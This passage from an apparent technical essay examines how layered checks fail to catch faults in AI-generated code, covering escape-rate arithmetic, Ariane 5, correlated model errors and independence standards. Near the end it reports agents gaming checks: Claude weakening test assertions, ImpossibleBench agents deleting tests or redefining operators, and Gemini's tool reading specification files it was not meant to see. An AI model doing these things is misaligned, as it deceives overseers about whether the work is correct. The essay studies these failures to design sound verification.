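| Wrong values | 50% | 10% | 40% | 95% | 3.8% | 1.9% |
| Incompatibilities | 30% | 70% | 10% | 90% | 6.3% | 1.9% |
| Mishandled bad input | 20% | 95% | 95% | 20% | 18.05% | 3.6% |

About 7.4% of all faults escape every layer. Multiplying the layers' average miss rates of 45%, 42% and 78.5% gives 14.8%, which is too high because the layers are strong on different faults, and the averages don't show this.

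Adding malformed-input testing cuts escaped faults by two thirds, from 22.2% of all faults, even though the layer catches only about a fifth of all faults. Mishandled bad input still makes up nearly half of the remaining escapes. Raising the layer's catch rate for that class from 80% to 90% would lower the total escape rate to 5.6%. Improving the expected values so that they catch 95% of wrong values would lower it only to about 6.5%.

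The result is sensitive to the assumption that the layers miss faults independently within a class. Suppose a fifth of the wrong-value faults are hard to find because they affect only very large numbers. Expected values miss 42% of these and compatibility tests miss 80%, while the miss rates for the other wrong-value faults are 2% and 30%. The averages for the class are still 10% and 40%, but total escapes rise from 7.4% to 8.9%.

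The most damaging kind of overlap is a fault that no layer can detect. If 5% of all faults are invisible to every layer and the rest behave as in the table, the escape rate becomes

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.074 \approx 12\%$$

Adding a second, equally good layer of each kind would reduce this only to 5.8%, even if we generously assume that the new layers miss independently of the old ones. A third set would reduce it to 5.1%, and no number of further layers of these kinds could bring it below 5%.

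These percentages count faults rather than the failures users experience, so a gate that lets through 7.4% of the faults could leave much more or much less than 7.4% of the failures. Littlewood and colleagues show that the same formulas apply if each fault is weighted by how often it makes the program fail. The number of faults released also depends on how many reach the gate, so if the generator writes ten times as much code of the same quality, the same gate will release ten times as many faults.

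### What layers catch in generated code

The closest measurement for generated code comes from Sion and April's experiment, which compared tests written from the specification alone with tests written after reading the code. It didn't use these three layers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small web-style services and wrote its own tests for them. The same model, in a fresh conversation, then acted as an independent verifier. With 46 planted faults and five runs, each set of tests had 230 chances to catch a fault.

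The generator's own tests caught 85% of the faults on average. Tests written from the specification caught 91%, tests written with access to the code caught 94%, and the two phases together caught 95%. In the combined version, the specification phase found 213 of the 230 and the code-reading phase found 193. If the phases had missed faults independently, both would have missed about 3 (17 × 37 / 230), but both missed 10. Five of those 10 were the same fault in the equipment-loan service, which neither phase found in any run.

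The code-reading phase found 84% of all the planted faults, but only 7 of the 17 (41%) that the specification phase had missed. To measure what an additional layer contributes, a team should test it on faults that the other layers missed, because easy faults can inflate the overall detection rate. Hamidi and colleagues collected 73,785 faulty programs from five models, and about 16% of them failed more than 99% of the tests, so almost any layer would have caught those.

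Sion and April also tried GPT-5.5 as the verifier. It caught 85% of the faults, ten percentage points fewer than the Claude verifier, although a model from a different provider might be expected to add diversity. They tested only one pair of models, so they can't separate the effect of using a different provider from a difference in ability. All the faults were planted, because the generator's own programs passed every hidden test.

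### Safeguards after release

The safeguards that correspond to the later nuclear levels take effect when the program runs. A staged rollout at first sends only a small share of the traffic to the new version. Monitoring checks for problems, and a rollback returns users to the old version. A sandbox limits which files, memory and network connections the program can use.

In the service with ten million requests a day, a fault that affects one request in 10,000 would cause about 1,000 failures on the first day of a full release. If the new version starts with 1% of the traffic, there will be about 10, and a team that notices them can roll back before the other users see any. But the method works badly for rare faults. A fault that affects one request in ten million has a 99% chance of causing no failure during a day at 1%, so the rollout would continue.

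Monitoring needs an oracle too. Most automatic monitors count crashes, errors and slow responses, much as a fuzzer does, so they would miss a decoder that promptly returns the wrong answer, 5634. Customer complaints and accounts that don't balance can reveal such errors. They can even reveal a misread specification, since customers judge the program by what they need. Regressions in Bun came to light this way when people reported them after the merge. Sion and April propose turning each incident into a new requirement or open question for future releases.

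A sandbox can limit harm from a fault that nobody knows about. If buffa's decoder had run in a separate process with its own memory limit, the message full of unknown fields would have stopped that process and left the rest of the server running.

Because these safeguards work differently from the three test layers, they can help with faults that none of those layers can detect. If they contained half of the faults that escape the tests before serious harm occurred, the share of faults that cause such harm would fall from 12% to 6%. However, a rollback can't recall a payment or make leaked data private again, and it may fail if the new version has saved data that the old one can't read. The argument for putting prevention first in nuclear safety therefore applies here too.

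### Order, cost and false alarms

In the escape model, the order of the layers makes no difference to what gets through, because the product is the same either way. It does affect the cost if the gate stops at the first failure. Suppose the expected-value tests take one minute, the compatibility tests ten and the malformed-input tests sixty, and each program has one fault from the first version of the example. Running the layers in that order takes 18.8 minutes on average:

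$$1 + 0.45 \times 10 + 0.2215 \times 60 \approx 18.8$$

Each later layer's weight is the chance that the fault reaches it. In the opposite order, the average is 68 minutes. A correct program takes 71 minutes in any order. Running all the layers at once shortens the wait and gives the developer a full list of failures, but it uses all the computing every time. After a repair, the gate must rerun every layer.

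Extra layers also cost money to build. In Sion and April's study, writing tests from the specification used about 67,000 tokens (the units of text by which providers usually charge) per service, on top of those used to build it. Adding the second phase brought this to about 126,000, nearly doubling the cost, and raised detection from 91% to 95%. The improvement may justify the cost for a payment service but not for a script that renames files.

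False alarms are a less obvious cost. If layer $l$ wrongly blocks a correct program with probability $f_l$, and these mistakes are independent, the gate as a whole blocks it with probability

$$1 - \prod_l (1 - f_l)$$

If three layers have independent false-alarm rates of 2%, 5% and 1%, together they block 7.8% of correct programs, almost the sum of the three rates. Each new layer multiplies the escape rate by a factor below one, but adds nearly all of its own false-alarm rate to the total. As generators improve, a larger share of the blocked programs will be correct. If 7.4% of faulty programs escape the gate and one program in ten is faulty, about 43% of the blocked programs are correct. If only one in fifty is faulty, about 81% are.

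False alarms can accumulate quickly when tests are combined. Sion and April's combined tests blocked 14 of 15 correct programs. Most of these blocks came from a mistake in the software that ran the tests, which called certain test functions without their inputs and recorded a failure for every program. With that mistake corrected, each phase alone blocked 6 of the 15, and the two together blocked 8.

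Only 0.7% of the tests in the combined set were wrong, but one wrong test is enough to block a release. Among a hundred tests, each with a 0.7% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 50%. Sion and April recommend that the gate report which tests the generator disputes and why, so that a person can resolve the dispute quickly. Most of the false blocks in their study came from tests that the generator's objections had already shown to be wrong.

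### Extra layers and carelessness

People may take less care over one layer when they know that others follow. An engineer might skip a tedious hand calculation because the compatibility tests will probably catch the error, and a reviewer might skim the code because three suites have passed. Judging by the example, this could cancel most of the benefit of adding a layer. With careful expected-value and compatibility tests but no malformed-input tests, 22.2% of faults escape. Adding malformed-input tests reduces this to 7.4%. But if people then relax and the catch rates of the two older layers fall by a quarter, 19% escape. If they fall by a third, 23.8% escape, which is more than with the two careful layers alone.

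Nuclear regulators and operators have faced the same temptation. The IAEA states that having several elements of defence does not justify continuing to run a plant when one is missing. It also says that accident management "may not be used to excuse design deficiencies at prior levels". Reason observes that organisations with unusually few accidents, such as air traffic control centres, expect to make errors, rehearse familiar failures, and try to imagine new ones. He says individuals find it hard to stay uneasy for long, so the organisation has to keep reminding them.

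This answers the objection only if somebody checks each layer separately. A gate that records only a final "pass" does not show that one layer has deteriorated, because the other layers may catch the faults it misses. A team can set a minimum catch rate for each layer and periodically measure the actual rate by planting faults of each class without telling the people who maintain the tests. In the example, if the expected-value tests used to catch 36 of 40 planted wrong-value faults and now catch 27, their catch rate has fallen by a quarter, and the team can repair them before the next release.

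## Shared causes that defeat several layers at once

If 5% of faults are invisible to every layer, adding more layers of the same kinds can't bring the escape rate below 5%. Many of these faults have a shared cause, meaning that one source of error makes both the code and its checks wrong, or makes several checks wrong together. Planting faults in the code is a poor way to measure shared-cause faults because it changes only the code and leaves the expected values correct.

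### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. It carried two inertial reference systems, one active and one on standby, to measure its orientation and movement. The two had identical hardware and software, according to the Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

Each unit ran a routine for aligning its sensors before launch. The routine converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't hold anything above 32,767. At 36.7 seconds the value exceeded that limit in the standby unit, which shut down. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later, a gap so short that ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) describes the failures as simultaneous. The active unit then sent diagnostic data. The main computer treated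 these as flight data and swivelled the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

The software came from Ariane 4 almost unchanged. On that rocket, the routine ran for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that a late hold in the countdown wouldn't force a long realignment. The feature had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it, but the project kept it for commonality with Ariane 4. Engineers had identified seven variables whose conversion could fail. They protected only four, because the computer had a workload target of 80% and they believed the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of horizontal velocity on Ariane 4, but horizontal velocity built up five times as fast on Ariane 5.

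Several stages of testing could have caught the error. But the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the units' specification, so the equipment tests, though otherwise rigorous, never simulated it. The full-system simulations did cover the trajectory, but they replaced both units with software models, partly because the engineers thought the equipment tests had fully qualified the units. Reviewers didn't notice the gap. After the accident, investigators ran the units' software with the recorded trajectory, and it failed in the same way.

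Sion and April use a formula that helps to locate this kind of mistake. Let $P$ be the program, $S$ its specification, $W$ the assumptions about the environment it will run in, and $R$ what people need from it. Reading $\models$ as "guarantees", a correct development satisfies

$$P \models S \qquad \text{and} \qquad S \wedge W \models R$$

The specification required the inertial units to shut down after any software error, and they did. The assumption about horizontal velocity, which belongs to $W$, was false on Ariane 5, but testers working from $S$ had no reason to question it. The standby unit couldn't help because the designers had intended it for random hardware failures, whereas a design error affects both copies of a program.

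### Which layers each cause defeats

Flight 501 combined an incomplete specification, a copied program and an input that nobody tried. Generated code adds some causes of its own:

| Shared cause | Expected values | Compatibility tests | Malformed-input tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or ambiguous specification | Wrong | Suites based on it are wrong, but existing programs may still differ | Rejection rules are wrong, but crash checks work |
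| One model behind code and oracle | Wrong where the model is wrong | Work, unless the model also ported the tests or judges the differences | Crash checks work, but cases the model didn't think of are missing |
| Different models with similar training | Wrong where the models share an error | Work, unless the models judge the differences | Crash checks work, but cases no model thought of are missing |
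| Copied bug in the reference | Work if they come from the specification | Defeated | Crash checks work, but comparisons with the reference are defeated |
| Inputs no layer tries | Defeated | Defeated | Defeated |
| Common library or toolchain | Defeated if they use it | Defeated if they use it | Defeated if they use it |
| Generator can change its checks | Defeated if it can edit them | Defeated if it can edit them | Defeated if it can edit them |

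An ambiguous specification defeats a gate when everyone resolves the ambiguity the same way. One easy precaution is to have someone list the open questions before seeing any code. Sion and April deliberately left five points open in one specification, including whether case-insensitive matching extends beyond plain English letters. A Claude verifier that started from the specification raised the matching question in four runs out of five. The Claude builder never raised it, and neither did a verifier that had the code from the start. No model raised the question of whether an administrator may read every document, although the researchers had used it to illustrate an open point.

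### One model behind the code and the oracle

If the same model writes the code and the expected values, any mistaken assumption it makes can enter both, even if it derives the values in a fresh conversation without seeing the code.

Zietsman (2026) planted a bug in a function that calculated an aircraft's reserve fuel. The rule is 30 minutes of flight for jets and 45 for piston aircraft, and the bug swapped the two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed the function five times, and each time it stated the swapped figures as the official rule and declared the code correct. If Claude had written the function and its tests, both would probably have contained the error.

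Zietsman argues that AI review is circular without an external specification. A reviewer that has only the code must infer the intended behaviour from it, and so ends up comparing the code with itself. If the generator and the reviewer also come from the same model family, they tend to miss the same faults. Zietsman concludes that a pipeline needs an external specification to remove the circularity and different models to reduce the overlap in missed faults.

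Zietsman means specifications written as executable scenarios, which are short structured statements of a situation, an action and the required result that a program can run as tests. Small experiments compared them with AI review that had no specification. Without a specification, Claude caught five textbook bugs, such as an off-by-one error, in every run. Of five violations of professional conventions, it caught three in every run, a fourth in four of the five runs, and the fifth in none. The violation it always missed was a function that interpolated interest rates linearly, whereas bond markets use a log-linear method. All five reviews of that function raised a concern about sorting instead.

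The textbook bugs show that the argument is too strong as a general claim. Claude had no specification for those functions, but it had learned in training what a binary search should do, and that knowledge served as an external reference. The argument is most convincing for rules that are rare in training data or exist only in a company's internal documents. A mistake in the experiment supports this reading. The comments above the functions originally stated the professional conventions, so the reviewer could check the code against them, and Zietsman had to remove them to test review without a specification.

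The scenarios caught every bug in all the experiments, but they were bound to do well because each one targeted a bug the experimenter already knew about. An executable specification can also be wrong, and Zietsman leaves such errors to user testing. Zietsman argues that scenarios now take much less effort to write because AI can draft them for people to review. If the model that generates the code also drafts the scenarios, and the reviewer only skims them, the model's assumptions enter the specification as well as the code.

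### Does a second vendor's model make an independent check?

A common remedy is to have another company's model write or review the tests. It would work well if the two models made unrelated mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the two models agreed 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% for random choices.

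Sharing a vendor made little difference on the first leaderboard. In the researchers' regression, two models of average accuracy gave the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both missed if they came from different companies, and about 62% if they came from the same one. Accuracy mattered more, and the figure rises to about 74% for two models from different companies that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Errors in the answer key may explain part of this increase, because two models that both answer a mislabelled question correctly are counted as making the same mistake, and more accurate models will do so more often.

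Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions by chance, so raw agreement says little about shared weaknesses. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, the measure is

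$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The similarity measure $\kappa$ is 0 for independent models and rises towards 1 as their answers converge. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. $\kappa$ was higher in the more accurate groups. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

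They also found that models used as judges favour models similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as the judge, gave Qwen2.5-7B a score of 71% and Llama-3.1-70B a score of 67%, although their accuracies on multiple-choice versions of the questions were 41% and 51%. A team that has a model grade its generated tests could run into the same bias.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a legal question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so in about nine tenths of the cases the vote got wrong, some model had the right answer and anyone who investigated every disagreement would have had a warning.

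These percentages apply only when both models are wrong. If a generator has misunderstood a rule, let $q$ be the chance that the verifier gets it wrong too, and $a$ the chance that they then give the same wrong answer. The error passes with probability

$$q \times a$$

If we assume for illustration that $q$ is 30%, then 18% of the generator's misunderstandings get through when $a$ is 60%, and 26% when $a$ is 87%. Multiple-choice questions limit wrong answers to the listed options, while programs can be wrong in far more ways, so $a$ may well be lower for programs.

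For code, the closest evidence comes from Nogueira and colleagues, who calculated how many standard deviations the shared failures of two programs lay above the number expected if the programs failed independently. The average was 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases, where a second check matters most. Among pairs of models, the scores ranged from 0.80 for GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 2.40 for Claude 3 Haiku with DeepSeek-Coder-V2. Both pairs cross vendors, so changing the vendor does little by itself to ensure that programs fail independently. The smallest-circle mistake also appeared in programs by models from several vendors.

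In this study, the stronger models had less in common with the others, which seems to contradict Kim and Goel. The results probably differ because only a few of the twelve models were strong, so the strong models were mostly compared with weaker ones. Goel and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy.

Zietsman's last experiment tested the remedy more directly. Four reviewers each examined five functions that broke a professional rule, without a specification. The table gives the number of runs out of five in which each reviewer caught the bug:

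| Rule the code broke | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft reserve fuel | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the gas industry's day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity billing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A team with Claude as its first reviewer would have caught no more bugs by adding Codex, but would have caught the fuel error by adding Gemini. None of the four models applied the rule that codes for external causes, such as accidents, can't be a patient's principal diagnosis. Five planted bugs are far too few to rank the models, but they show that the benefit of adding a reviewer depends on which model the team adds and which rule the code breaks.

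Sion and April's GPT-5.5 verifier did not have a higher detection rate than the Claude verifier on any of the 46 planted faults, perhaps only because it was the weaker model. Zietsman cites a more favourable result by Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen, in which selecting for diversity among several models' solutions recovered up to 95% of the gain that independent models would have given.

On this evidence, a second vendor's model can be a useful extra check, but a team shouldn't call it independent without testing whether it is. One way is to collect cases where the generator got the expected value wrong, have the second model derive those values from the specification, and count how often it makes the same error.

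### Copied bugs, untried inputs and common tools

Comparing a port with several references can expose a bug it copied from one of them, but established programs can share errors too. Bitcoinfuzz feeds the same generated inputs to different Bitcoin and Lightning programs. According to *The state of Bitcoinfuzz* (2025), many implementations treated one malformed currency field as a length error instead of properly checking its text encoding. Comparing any two of these implementations would have shown no disagreement. The tool easily exposes bugs that only one program has, such as an overflow in LND that turned a large expiry time into a negative one.

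Ethereum also has several competing client programs. Shastry points out in *Trust No Single Witness* that nobody can declare any one of them correct, and describes even the executable specification as "partial and fallible".

A reference program can also introduce errors into the expected values. Sion and April ran each generated test on a reference program and counted the test as valid if the reference passed. One specification didn't say whether to accept passwords containing only characters that a computer can't encode, and the reference happened to accept them. Tests that required programs to accept such passwords therefore counted as valid, and they blocked two correct programs.

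A gate can miss an input even when nobody has misunderstood anything. In one of Sion and April's services, a client can attach a key to a payment so that a retry doesn't charge the customer twice. The key must belong to the user, and the builder's code handled this correctly in every run. But the builder's tests never checked it, so they still passed when the researchers planted a fault that tied the key to a single session. The tests caught neither this fault nor a similar one in ten chances, while a verifier that started from the specification and later read the code caught them six times.

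Every layer depends on the software that runs the tests. Sion and April's faulty test runner accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that had seemed invalid. A builder spotted the problem when it rejected the failures and left its code unchanged. Because the fault made correct programs fail, someone had a reason to investigate. An error that makes wrong programs pass is harder to notice. Suppose the runner saves results as ordinary JSON numbers and a JavaScript program compares them. The rounding that affected the JavaScript reference library would let a varint decoder pass with 9,007,199,254,740,992 when the expected value is 9,007,199,254,740,993. The same rounding would hide the error whichever reference was used.

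A generator that can edit its checks can defeat all of them, even if the code and the checks share no mistakes. In one documented case, Claude weakened assertions in the Messages API port. Sion and April also cite ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict their specifications, so an agent can pass only by taking a shortcut. The agents' shortcuts ranged from deleting tests to redefining operators. Read access can also cause problems. In Zietsman's experiment, Gemini's command-line tool opened the specification files on the disk before answering, and Zietsman had to repeat the runs in a sandbox. Before each run, a gate should confirm that its files match the version a person approved.

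### Independence in standards

DO-178C, the main standard for software on civil aircraft, assigns software to levels according to the harm a failure could do. At Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, 30 of the 71 objectives require independence, compared with 18 of 69 at Level B and 5 of 62 at Level C. Independence means that somebody other than the developer of an item verifies it, or that a tool does equivalent work. For example, the person who writes code from a set of detailed requirements shouldn't also write the test cases for those requirements.

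IEEE 1012, a general standard for verification, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence, which Sion and April adapt to agents. Technical independence means the verifier doesn't share the builder's conversation, reasoning or files, and it may use a different model. Managerial independence means the builder's software can't start, configure or stop the verifier. In place of financial independence, they require that the verifier's objective not be tied to the builder's success, because a verifier rewarded for approving results has the same incentive as the builder.

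They add five working conditions:

- The builder's own tests never count as sufficient evidence.
- The builder receives counterexamples, but never the verifier's tests.
- The verifier derives its first tests from the specification, and freezes them before it sees the code.
- The verifier reports faults but doesn't repair them, because a verifier that repairs code becomes a second builder.
- The final report lists what nobody verified, and a person makes the release decision.

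Both approaches separate the roles of builder and verifier, but they differ on what makes a verifier separate. DO-178C's rule was written for people, and two engineers usually have different experience, whereas two conversations with one model have identical training. Sion and April accept a fresh conversation as separate, and their experiment gives this some support. The fresh Claude verifier had a higher detection rate than the builder's tests on 11 of the 46 planted faults and a lower rate on one. But the builder never misread a specification, so the experiment didn't test whether a fresh conversation catches misreadings.

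DO-178C is stricter about tools. A team that relies on a verification tool without checking its output may have to qualify the tool, which means producing evidence that it works as required. That rule is aimed at problems like the faulty test runner.

Neither approach makes the specification independent. Someone from another company could have tested Ariane's inertial units against their specification and still had no reason to try the new trajectory, because the specification omitted it. DO-178C requires checking software requirements against system requirements, which can expose such an omission if the system requirements include the missing information. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board recommended putting trajectory data into specifications and tests, and identifying every implicit assumption about the values that equipment supplies. It also recommended that reviews include outsiders and examine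 the substance of arguments instead of confirming that checks had been done.

### Tracing common origins

A team can look for shared causes before release by working out where the code and its checks came from:

1. List everything that the code and each oracle were derived from, including documents, people, models, examples, libraries and tools.
2. Trace each entry back one more step. For a reference library, for instance, find out which specification its authors used and whether they copied another library.
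3. Mark every entry that the code shares with an oracle, or that two oracles share.
4. For each marked entry, imagine a specific error in it and predict which test would fail. If no test would, replace the entry for at least one oracle or have someone check it separately.
5. Try the most important predictions by putting the error into the entry, rebuilding whatever depends on it and running the gate.

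The tenth byte of a varint can contribute only one bit to a 64-bit number. Suppose a team wants its decoder to reject a tenth byte with any other bits set, and writes in its specification that "only the lowest bit of the tenth byte counts". The generator interprets this to mean that the decoder should ignore the other bits. Given nine bytes of 0x80 followed by 0x02, the decoder then returns 0 instead of reporting an error.

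Every layer passes. The same model, in a fresh conversation, reads the sentence in the same way and gives 0 as the expected value. The reference is Google's C++ decoder, which also ignores surplus bits in a final tenth byte, so the comparison finds no difference. Google's conformance suite has no test for this case. The generated negative cases expect 0 too, and the fuzzer sees no crash. The team's list of origins looks like this:

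| Origin | Decoder | Expected values | Comparison with C++ | Negative cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's sentence on the tenth byte | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The generator's model | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The official description of varints | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google's C++ decoder | No | No | Yes | No |
| The test runner | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The sentence and the model are the most likely causes. Decoding the input by hand shows that the number doesn't fit in 64 bits, but not whether to reject it or drop the extra bit, so the person checking has to ask whoever made the rule. The team can then replace the sentence with two examples: nine bytes of 80 followed by 01 give 2⁶³, and nine followed by 02 give an error. The current decoder fails the second example.

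The comparison with C++ doesn't depend on the sentence, but it missed the fault because the C++ decoder happens to do what the generator thought the team wanted. A second reference, prost 0.13.3, would expose a difference because it rejects the number. According to its developer, buffa rejects it too, but Claude wrote most of buffa, so if Claude is also the generator, the code and the reference again depend on the same model. Shastry, who blogs as bshastry, suggests deriving one oracle from prose and another from code. Here, that means keeping both the hand-worked examples and the comparison with prost. To check the test runner, the team can give it a decoder that always returns 0 and confirm that tests fail.

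Even then, the programs share some origins. Every program in the comparison ultimately depends on the official description of varints, which does not specify how to handle surplus bits, so the team had to make a rule. The people who list the origins may also miss some, such as an older decoder that the developers of two libraries both learned from. The new examples also depend on the team's decision to reject surplus bits, so none of them can show that the decision was wrong. If a customer's encoder sends numbers with surplus bits and the customer expects the decoder to accept them, all the tests will still pass, and the team will probably learn of the problem from the customer.
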